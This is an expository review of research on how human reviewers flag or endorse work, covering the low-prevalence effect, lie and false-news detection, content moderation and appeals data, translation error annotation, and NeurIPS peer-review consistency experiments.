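The low-prevalence effect is mainly a change of threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Discriminability differed by only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. But these problems seem unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two measures.

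A higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. If B is the base rate and both kinds of error cost the same, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

ln[(1 − B)/B] / d-prime

The reviewer in the worked example has a d-prime of about 2.1. If 1% of outputs are bad and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best criterion is about 2.2. With that criterion, the reviewer would miss more than 85% of the bad outputs but wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 good ones. If missing a bad output does 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best criterion is zero, and the reviewer would miss only 14%. Flagging less as errors become rare is therefore reasonable when checking spelling but dangerous when screening for cancer, where a miss does far more harm.

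Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every display whether they had been right, perhaps because almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. When people sort items one at a time into categories with no clear boundary, and one category becomes rarer, they start to put milder cases into it, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In search tasks, though, withholding feedback usually shrinks or removes the prevalence effect without reversing it.

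If this carries over to AI work, two reviewers could respond to the same improvement in opposite ways, without either getting better or worse at telling good work from bad. A reviewer who checks code for bugs and soon learns whether each piece worked may start to let more bugs through, while one who marks essays for "serious problems" without an answer key may start to flag trivial ones.

The prevalence effect takes away part of the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad outputs when half of all outputs are bad, but 40% when only 2% are bad, which is roughly the change laboratory studies report. For every 1,000 outputs, the number of missed bad outputs falls from 50 to 8. It would have fallen to 2 if the reviewer had still missed only 10%.

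The total number of missed errors can still rise if there is more to review. If the better system produces ten times as much work, the reviewer in this example misses 80 errors instead of 50. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a similar point in a theoretical model of institutions such as patent offices. In the model, the number of undetected errors is the number of outputs, times the chance that each contains an error, times the chance that reviewers miss it. Naito adds that reviewers are more likely to miss an error when they have more to review than they have time for. Institutions may not notice, because they see only the errors that reviewers catch.

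The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, making people respond more slowly, and adding more common targets alongside the rare ones. People found more of the rare targets only when the group inserted short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target rather than better at telling targets from non-targets.

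### Giving up the search

A reviewer can stop after finding a serious flaw, but one who has found nothing must decide when to stop looking. Suppose a 20-step proof has one wrong step, and the reviewer checks the steps in random order and always recognises the wrong one. Finding it takes 10.5 steps on average, while endorsing a correct proof takes all 20. A reviewer who stops after 12 steps will miss the flaw 40% of the time.

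When reviewers give up early, their endorsements become less reliable, and nobody can tell from the verdict how far they got. Their flags don't become wrong. Provided that reviewers recognise flaws correctly, flags therefore take less effort than endorsements, and a larger share of them are right. Flagging has no advantage in error rates, though, because every flaw in an unchecked step is a missed flag.

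The prevalence effect may arise because people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner, or because they need more evidence before calling something a target. In displays that change as people search, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to the evidence people need. People can look straight at a rare target and still not report it. Responding more slowly also doesn't fix the effect, which suggests that time is not the main problem.

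Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that wandering attention accounts for most of the misses. A person who is thinking about something else can't tell good from bad, so frequent lapses should reduce discriminability. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined show no consistent reduction, so lapses are probably not the whole explanation. The distinction matters in practice because a break might restore a reviewer's attention but would not change how much evidence they demand.

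### Calling something false

After searching for errors, the reviewer still has to turn an impression into a verdict. Lie-detection experiments isolate this step fairly well because judges watch or listen to a short statement, often under a minute long, and then call it true or false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so endorsing was easier than flagging as measured by error rates.

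This gap comes from the threshold. People have a truth bias: they call statements true more often than false, so they would classify more truths than lies correctly even if they were guessing. Average d-prime was only 0.24, so with a neutral threshold the same judges would have been right about 55% of the time on both truths and lies. In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also disbelieved more truths, which supports the same conclusion.

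In the same experiments, flags did better than endorsements on a different measure. When half the statements were lies, 56% of "lie" verdicts were right, compared with 54% of "truth" verdicts. The difference is small but statistically reliable. It also follows from the truth bias, because when people are reluctant to call a statement a lie, they are more likely to be right when they do.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because that means calling the speaker a liar. A reviewer has less reason to worry about offending an AI system, and people judging news headlines, or clinicians checking AI drafts, may have a different bias. But being less trusting would not be enough to make someone a better judge. Earlier research described in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* links trust to a stronger truth bias but not to a difference in accuracy.

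### Rejecting options and choosing them

A reviewer comparing several outputs can pick the good ones or reject the bad ones. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, argued that people give more weight to an option's merits when choosing and to its defects when rejecting. In one problem, people decided a sole-custody case between two parents, one average in every respect and the other with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. When asked whom to award custody to, 64% picked the second parent, and when asked whom to deny it to, 55% picked that same parent.

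This has not held up as a general rule. If it had, asking reviewers to reject outputs would make them pay more attention to flaws. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like the original, two gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect. The average effect was almost exactly zero. In the custody problem, 54% of those asked to award custody chose the second parent, and 48% of those asked to deny custody denied it to that parent. A separate replication project had also failed to reproduce the original custody result.

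The new data better fit a different explanation, the accentuation hypothesis. It holds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to differences between the options when choosing. They therefore favor the option that is better overall more strongly when choosing than when rejecting. That would make choosing more demanding than rejecting. But the hypothesis is about how people weigh differences they have already noticed, and it gives no reason to think that either instruction helps them notice more.

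A finding more relevant to flagging is that people keep more options when they narrow a list by eliminating bad ones than when they pick out good ones. In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), the longer lists that people kept when eliminating candidate answers to a question were also more likely to include the right one. This doesn't show that eliminating helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer anyway. The paper's explanation is that people use separate thresholds for ruling an option out and ruling it in.

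Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, tested this explanation with realistic career decisions. They proposed that people eliminating options start with every option on the list and need a reason to remove one, while people selecting options start with an empty list and need a reason to add one. The instruction should then matter most for middling options, and they found that it did. For example, if someone would rule out four of ten options, rule in three and is undecided about the rest, elimination leaves six on the list because the undecided ones stay, and selection leaves three.

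People seem to find elimination natural when there is a right answer. In *Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options* (2002), about 70% of participants chose to narrow lists with a right answer by excluding options. Elimination leaves undecided options on the list, probably more of them when reviewers know little about the subject, since *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002) found a larger gap between including and excluding options among people who knew less.

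## Content moderation and fact-checking

Social media platforms leave a post up unless they find a reason to remove it. In a typical system, a user or an automated classifier flags a post, and a moderator or another program decides whether it breaks the rules. If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal, and the platform may restore it. The other posts stay up, mostly without anyone examining them. The platform hasn't judged an unflagged post, even though the public can read it just as if a moderator had endorsed it.

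The volume of posts makes it hard for platforms to review every one instead of relying on flags. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that hundreds of billions of items were produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and that the company removed less than 1% of them. If moderators spent ten seconds on each of 200 billion items, Meta would need more than a million of them working full time. Flags direct its moderators to the posts most likely to need attention.

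The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a platform to tell users why it removed their content and lets them challenge the decision, as the European Commission explains. These rules don't apply to a post that nobody has flagged, because there is no decision to explain or challenge.

### How often removals are wrong

About 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by Meta's own standards in the first half of 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). To estimate this share, reviewers relabel a sample of the removed items. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review an item, with a third breaking any tie. Yet in the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items. The false rejection rate can be tiny even when a noticeable share of flags are wrong, because good posts vastly outnumber bad ones.

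Appeals produce much higher figures. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent bodies that settle disputes out of court overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These figures don't measure how often removals are wrong overall, since people probably appeal more often when they have a good case.

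Disputed decisions to leave posts up are not upheld more often than disputed removals. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), one of the independent bodies, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes in which it could review the content. It also hears complaints about posts that a platform has declined to remove, and Euronews (2026) reports that it overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech. The disputed cases are again a selected group, so the 70% does not show that moderators make more mistakes when they leave posts up than when they remove them.

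### What platforms learn about unflagged posts

Counting flags cannot show how many bad posts a platform has missed. By 2021, of the hate speech that Facebook removed, the company was finding over 97% before any user reported it. That percentage would be the same however many hateful posts the company had missed, and Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Facebook (2019) pointed out that content nobody detects or reports can do more harm than content the company removes too slowly.

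*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with gaps in user reports. Users report many harms too rarely, and some don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. Pinterest therefore has a language model label a random sample of content every day to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given rule. A simple random sample would contain very few violations, so the system is more likely to pick content that many people saw or that a classifier scores as risky. It then corrects for this by giving those items less weight. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with the number of user reports that Pinterest confirms.

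A reviewer must still label the sample, and the reviewer's errors distort the estimate. Suppose 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, and the reviewer misses 10% of it. If the reviewer also wrongly flags one in 1,000 good items, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true rate, and more than half of the apparent violations are false alarms. The missed violations lower the estimate by only 0.01 percentage points. Pinterest therefore adjusts its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false flags, while requiring it to catch a minimum share of violations. So a platform needs very accurate flags even to measure how good its unflagged content is.

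A change in how reviewers label content can also look like a change in the content itself. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected their labelling of the samples.

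Sampling lets a platform endorse its content as a whole, but not any particular post. It also doesn't directly give the false acceptance rate, because prevalence is measured in views and removals are measured in items, and one missed post may have a million views or none.

### Telling false news from true news

Moderators and fact-checkers also have to judge the posts they do examine. The best evidence on how ordinary people judge news comes from experiments where they rate the accuracy of headlines. Calling a headline false counts as flagging it, and calling it true counts as endorsing it.

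*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and 298 of the 303 estimates showed a difference in the same direction. People were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32).

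The second result, that errors were smaller for false headlines than for true ones, could arise simply because people are suspicious of news, even if flagging is no easier than endorsing. Pfänder and Altay measured how far the average rating of each kind of headline was from a perfect score. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the unweighted averages were 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. If people rated every headline 0.05 lower, the errors would be 0.45 and 0.31. They would seem better at spotting false news, but the gap between their average ratings of true and false headlines would still be 0.24.

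Other results in the same meta-analysis suggest that the threshold is responsible. People were far more sceptical of headlines that went against their politics (a difference of 0.78 in d), but no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Adding a picture and an introductory sentence also raised scepticism without detectably changing discernment. For the studies that provided individual ratings, Pfänder and Altay confirmed their main findings with the signal detection measures of discriminability and threshold.

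*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) applied signal detection theory to 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American studies. It found no overall bias towards calling news true or false. People were right about 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.9 and a criterion very close to zero. Bias varied widely between studies, with some leaning towards "true", some towards "false", and some neither way.

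The two meta-analyses may disagree partly because the experiments used different response scales. Pfänder and Altay found a scepticism bias of 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, but about 0.22 in those with two possible answers. On a four-point scale, someone who rates a true headline "somewhat accurate" has more or less endorsed it, but their remaining doubt counts as an error. Pfänder and Altay conclude that the bias comes partly from people misclassifying headlines and partly from how confident they are.

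The choice of headlines also affects the results. Most studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites, which may tend to pick claims that already look doubtful. Three papers collected headlines automatically from news outlets soon after publication. In those studies, people were worse at telling true from false, and they were too trusting rather than too sceptical. The apparent advantage of flagging may therefore disappear when false claims are less obviously suspect.

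People in lie-detection experiments usually have a truth bias, the opposite of the scepticism that Pfänder and Altay found. The two researchers suggest that people expect most of what they are told in person to be true, but may not expect this of news, especially on social media.

Training can make people more suspicious of news without making them better at telling true from false. Sultan and colleagues cite research by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in which people caught more misinformation after an intervention, but only because they had become more likely to call news false. Greater suspicion is harmful when most news is true. If 5% of headlines were false and people judged them as accurately as participants did in Sultan and colleagues' data, only about 10% of the headlines they called false would be false.

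Moderators often have to work fast, which could affect how well they tell true content from false, how readily they flag it, or both. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which hurrying participants made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones but did not change their overall tendency to call news false.

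### Agreeing on good and bad comments

Many moderation rules concern qualities, such as toxicity, that are harder to verify than the truth of a headline. Researchers often measure agreement on such qualities with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also works with more than two reviewers and with graded scales. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

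Reviewers agree only moderately on which comments are toxic, so whether a comment is flagged depends partly on who reviews it. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained six students to label comments and measured their agreement at an alpha of 0.56. They list alphas of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier datasets.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three groups of Americans rated the same 25,500 comments. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the third as neither. The first two groups' average toxicity ratings each differed from the third group's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. For threats and profanity, the share was under 1%. This doesn't prove that threats are easier to recognise, because the toxicity scale had more points than the other scales and groups will seldom disagree about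 something that rarely occurs. Toxic comments were more common where the groups disagreed. For example, the third group rated 7.2% of comments as toxic where it disagreed strongly with African American raters, but 2.3% where disagreement was low.

Reviewers need to label good and bad qualities in the same way to show whether people agree more about the bad ones. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) did this with 11,973 comments from news sites in *Annotator in the Loop*. They hired a small team of annotators, discussed the definitions with them during training, and held weekly meetings about difficult examples. The annotators labelled four constructive attributes and two destructive ones, moral outrage and alienation (treating opponents as inferior or as outsiders). The table also gives alpha for an earlier dataset of similar size, which crowd workers had labelled without such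 discussions.

| Attribute | Type | Alpha, trained team | Alpha, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Constructive | 0.625 | 0.193 |
| Alienation | Destructive | 0.544 | 0.309 |
| Moral outrage | Destructive | 0.532 | 0.300 |
| Respect | Constructive | 0.489 | Not available |
| Compassion | Constructive | 0.442 | 0.217 |
| Reasoning | Constructive | 0.435 | 0.314 |

Average agreement is slightly higher for the destructive attributes (0.54) than for the constructive ones (0.50). But the trained team agreed most about curiosity and the crowd workers agreed most about reasoning, both constructive attributes. Because there are only two destructive attributes, the difference in averages is weak evidence that people agree more readily about what is bad.

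Clear definitions and training seem to matter more. Curiosity had the lowest agreement among the crowd workers but the highest in the trained team. Its definition mentions follow-up questions and attempts to clarify, which may have given annotators something specific to look for. Part of the improvement could also come from differences between the two sets of comments. In batches with more toxic comments, reasoning and compassion were scarce, and the trained team agreed less about them.

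Like kappa, alpha cannot show whether reviewers agree more on flags than on passes. Removing destructive comments would also not identify the constructive ones, because a comment can be free of outrage and alienation without being curious, compassionate or well reasoned.

### What readers infer from a missing warning

Platforms sometimes attach a warning to a false story instead of removing it. Readers may then assume that fact-checkers have approved the stories that have no warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues show in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that this inference can be rational. In their model, a reader starts with a belief about whether a headline is true and considers how likely fact-checkers are to check it and to make a mistake. The reader then believes the headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't.

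How much more confident readers should be that an unmarked headline is true depends on how many headlines the fact-checkers have covered. Suppose half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers never make mistakes. If they check half of the headlines and mark the false ones, an unmarked headline has a 67% chance of being true. If they check only 2%, the chance is 50.5%. Readers may overestimate how much has been checked. Developers can make the same mistake about code that comes back from review without comments.

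Pennycook and colleagues first tested the effect on 5,271 people, who each rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but also made unmarked headlines, including false ones, seem more accurate. Participants had some reason to trust the unmarked headlines more, since two-thirds of them were true, compared with half of the full set. A real platform's warnings would cover a much smaller share of false stories, so readers would have much less reason to trust unmarked headlines there.

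A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Marking some false headlines "FALSE" made people more willing to share the unmarked ones. This effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines "TRUE". Many participants who saw only "FALSE" labels assumed that unmarked headlines had been verified, and far fewer assumed this when they saw both labels. The "TRUE" label helped because it let readers tell endorsed headlines from those without a verdict. But a platform can use "TRUE" labels this way only if its reviewers can endorse stories reliably. A "not checked" label might work without endorsements, though neither experiment included one.

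The absence of a warning can be even harder to interpret when users write the corrections and the platform decides which to show. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied such a system on the Chinese platform Weibo in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*. Of the 42,853 corrections and other notes they collected, only 7.9% appeared beside the original post at the time. Another 54.5% concerned posts that were still accessible but did not display the note. A reader of one of those posts could not tell whether nobody had objected, the platform had rejected an objection, or a review was still pending. In May 2025 Weibo began paying users for approved notes. The number of notes rose sharply, but the evidence that more of them reached readers was inconclusive.

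## Crowdsourced ratings and scientific peer review

Moderators judge a post against a rule, but many reviewers have to judge how good something is. An organiser can ask them for an overall score or for a list of errors, which is a set of flags. Machine translation researchers have tried both on the same texts.

### Scoring translations and marking their errors

In 2020 the organisers of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, ranked translation systems from many research groups by scores from 0 to 100. Online crowd workers scored the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators scored the English-to-German ones. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then asked professional translators to mark the errors in the same translations.

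The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which they highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. MQM deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, or 0.1 if the minor error only concerns punctuation. It deducts 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. A translator who marks no errors in a passage gives it a perfect score, which amounts to endorsing it.

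Both sets of translations included human translations, which should rank near the top. To compare error marking with scoring, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score translations from 0 to 6. The human translations ranked as follows.

| Human translation | WMT scores | Crowd scores | Professional scores | Professional error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
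| English–German B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German P | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English A | Not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Expertise accounts for nearly all of the change in rank. Professionals who only gave scores also placed every human translation above every machine translation. Their English–German ranking differed from the MQM ranking only in the order of two neighbouring systems, and their Chinese–English ranking only by a tie. The crowd averages were noisier because crowd workers rated each passage once and professionals rated it three times, but this noise does not explain why the crowd workers placed translation P so low. P is a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

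The crowd workers were also more lenient. Their average scores for the ten English–German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Leniency alone, meaning a lower threshold for a good score, would raise every score without changing the order. But the crowd workers ranked the translations differently and scored them within a much narrower range, which suggests that they were also worse at telling good translations from bad ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier research on 11 languages in which crowd workers gave higher scores than professionals and corrected very little. The researchers thought that people without training might not notice subtle differences.

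Error marking did affect verdicts on individual passages, where the professionals' scores and their MQM results had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). This does not show which method was right. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people agree more with each other when they use MQM than when they give scores. Expertise may again explain some of that higher agreement.

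### When a list of errors is not enough

MQM is slow and needs trained experts. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method, ESA. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as major or minor, without categorizing it, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In a trial on English–German translations, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per passage with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM.

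The trial compared 13 translations of the same texts, 12 by machines and one by a person, which makes 78 pairs. ESA scores put 74 of the pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM evaluation, and so did a repeat of MQM with new professionals. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored the ESA scores and counted only the marked errors, the ranking was less accurate, even though the MQM evaluation they compared it with was itself a count of errors.

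An error count can mislead for at least two reasons. A long passage contains more errors than a short one of the same quality, and one mistake can affect several words. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb that means typing something in. Correcting the verb also requires a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked the same mistake twice. An overall score lets the annotator allow for both problems.

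Annotators may also notice a problem without marking it. To check that people were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, but marked the random words in only 56%. With MQM, the figures were 78% and 76%. A low score with no marked error still flags a translation as bad, but a system that counts only marked errors will miss it.

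How many errors people mark depends heavily on who is marking. WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per passage in these translations, while the professionals who repeated the MQM evaluation marked 0.53. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a passage is correct.

This difference also affects how reliable flags appear. When the second group repeated its own work two months later, only 29% of the marked errors overlapped. But 50% of the errors it marked overlapped with those marked by the WMT annotators, who had marked over six times as many. A reviewer who flags more will repeat more of another reviewer's flags, partly by chance.

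### Agreement on errors and on error-free passages

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measures agreement with the F1 score, which for two annotators equals specific agreement. In WMT's 2023 MQM data, human annotators reached 51% agreement on errors but only 10% on which passages had none. In the 2025 ESA data, agreement was 45% on errors and 47% on passages without them.

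The two figures in the 2023 result measure different things, so they support flags less strongly than they seem to. Two annotators count as agreeing on an error if their highlights overlap by even one character, but they agree that a passage has no errors only if neither finds anything wrong in it, and many of these passages were several paragraphs long. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators often disagreed about whether a small imperfection counted as an error. Error-free verdicts were also less common than most kinds of error in the 2023 data, and agreement on rare verdicts tends to be low.

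Agreement depends more consistently on how serious the error is. It was higher for major errors than for minor ones in both datasets (45% versus 33% in 2023, and 32% versus 23% in 2025). As translation systems improve, more of the remaining errors are minor, so flags on their output may become harder to reproduce.

A clear rule can produce much higher agreement. In the 2025 data, Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was below 0.67 for nearly every language pair but above 0.90 for English to Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions required a score of zero for translations into the wrong language. Annotators could apply this rule without judging quality. Language models given the same instruction still scored these translations highly.

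ESA and MQM are now standard for human evaluation at WMT, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). WMT's 2026 evaluation used ESA, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in 102,060 items. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that shows several translations of the same text side by side. With three Japanese translations shown together, professionals took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and gave all ten translations higher average scores. They may have been quicker partly because they let more small errors pass.

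### Separating the finding of errors from approval

An organiser can also assign finding errors and approving text to different people. Bernstein and colleagues did this in Soylent, a 2010 word-processing tool that sends text to crowd workers. In their Find-Fix-Verify workflow, one group of workers marks passages that need attention, and the tool keeps those that more than one worker marked. A second group rewrites these passages, and a third checks the rewrites.

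Checkers vote for the best rewrite when the tool has to insert a single correction, as in proofreading. They flag the bad rewrites when the tool offers the writer as many usable versions as possible, as in shortening text. In either case, a passage that nobody marks at the start goes through unchanged, without anyone having endorsed it.

Software can find some of the errors for annotators. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per passage when an AI system had already highlighted possible errors, compared with 0.5 when they worked alone. Confirming an error may well be easier than finding one, though some annotators may simply have accepted the system's suggestions.

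### Two committees for the same paper

Scientific conferences use reviewers' scores to decide whether to accept or reject each paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether a second committee would make the same decisions.

In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand to balance expertise. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

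The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They gave each paper its own pair of committees and did not tell the committees about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
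| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Agreement on acceptances | 51% | 49% |
| Agreement on rejections | 82% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other usually rejected it too. The 2021 rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those papers, agreement on rejections is 82% and kappa is 0.31.

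Authors may have added to the disagreement in 2021. They had to answer two sets of reviews, and for 50 papers they responded only to the set with the higher scores.

The higher agreement on rejections than on acceptances follows from the acceptance rate, so it doesn't show that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each of two committees accepts 25% of papers, including half of those the other accepts. Each committee then rejects about 83% of the papers the other rejects, compared with 50% agreement on acceptances.

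1. Both committees accept 12.5% of the papers.
2. Each committee also accepts 12.5% that the other rejects, so they disagree on 25%.
3. They both reject the remaining 62.5%.
4. Each committee rejects 75% of the papers, and the other committee agrees on 62.5 of those 75 percentage points, or 83% of them.

Each disagreement involves one acceptance and one rejection. Because there are three times as many rejections as acceptances, the disagreements affect half of the acceptances but only a sixth of the rejections.

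By luck alone, the second committee would repeat 25% of acceptances and 75% of rejections. Correcting for this, as kappa does, gives the same figure for both verdicts:

Acceptances: (50 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 1/3

Rejections: (83.3 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 1/3

Kappa was about one third in both experiments. If the conference accepted 75% of papers and kappa stayed the same, a second committee would repeat 83% of acceptances but only half of rejections. The experiments therefore don't show that rejecting a paper is more reliable than accepting one, after correcting for chance agreement.

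In the 2021 experiment, reviewers could also flag a paper for possible ethical problems, which they rarely did. Of the duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Agreement was about 13% on flags and 98% on passes, and kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure which papers they should flag.

### Choosing the very best papers

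Agreement also depends on how good a paper has to be to be selected. NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for this and the other chose 25, with 3 in common. They disagreed 8% less often than if they had chosen at random, compared with 35% less often for ordinary acceptance. Also accepting the best of the rejected papers would have raised the acceptance rate to 34% and left that reduction at 35%.

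Any noisy score would show some of this drop, because few papers are far above such a high threshold. The committees also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than its quality. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are better at deciding whether a paper is reasonably good than whether it is outstanding.

This difference is between two thresholds rather than between flagging and endorsing, so it doesn't show an advantage for flags. Someone who relies on reviewers to screen AI systems' research ideas may do better to ask them for a list of promising ideas than for the single best one.

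### What a rejection means

A selective conference may reject a paper even if no reviewer has found anything wrong with it. In 2021 the organisers planned to accept any paper on which the committees disagreed, unless one committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for this reason. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers eventually accepted both.

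Most rejections in the disputed cases therefore did not rest on an error that the other committee could easily check, such as a false step in a proof. A committee can reject a paper because it seems less interesting than others competing for the same places.

The organisers later showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the disputed papers. The chairs and supervisors considered the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought that the other committee had been right in 7%. One committee had sometimes found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

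Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference to estimate why reviewers disagree. Their model divides a score into three parts:

Score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The shared part accounts for about 46% of the variation in scores, individual opinion for 46%, and leniency for 9%. Leniency is a difference in threshold. Organisers can correct for it by comparing how each reviewer scores different papers, but this removes only a small part of the disagreement.

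In a simulation based on this model, with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted roughly 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The figure in the 2014 experiment was about 50%, which was within the margin of error because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Adding reviewers improved agreement in the simulation, but by less each time.

### Scores and later citations

Agreement can't show whether the committees were right, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count about seven years later. They put the citation counts on a logarithmic scale so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the results.

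Among the 414 accepted papers, there was no clear relationship between score and citations (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these, lower-scoring papers tended to receive fewer citations (correlation 0.22, standard error 0.04). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

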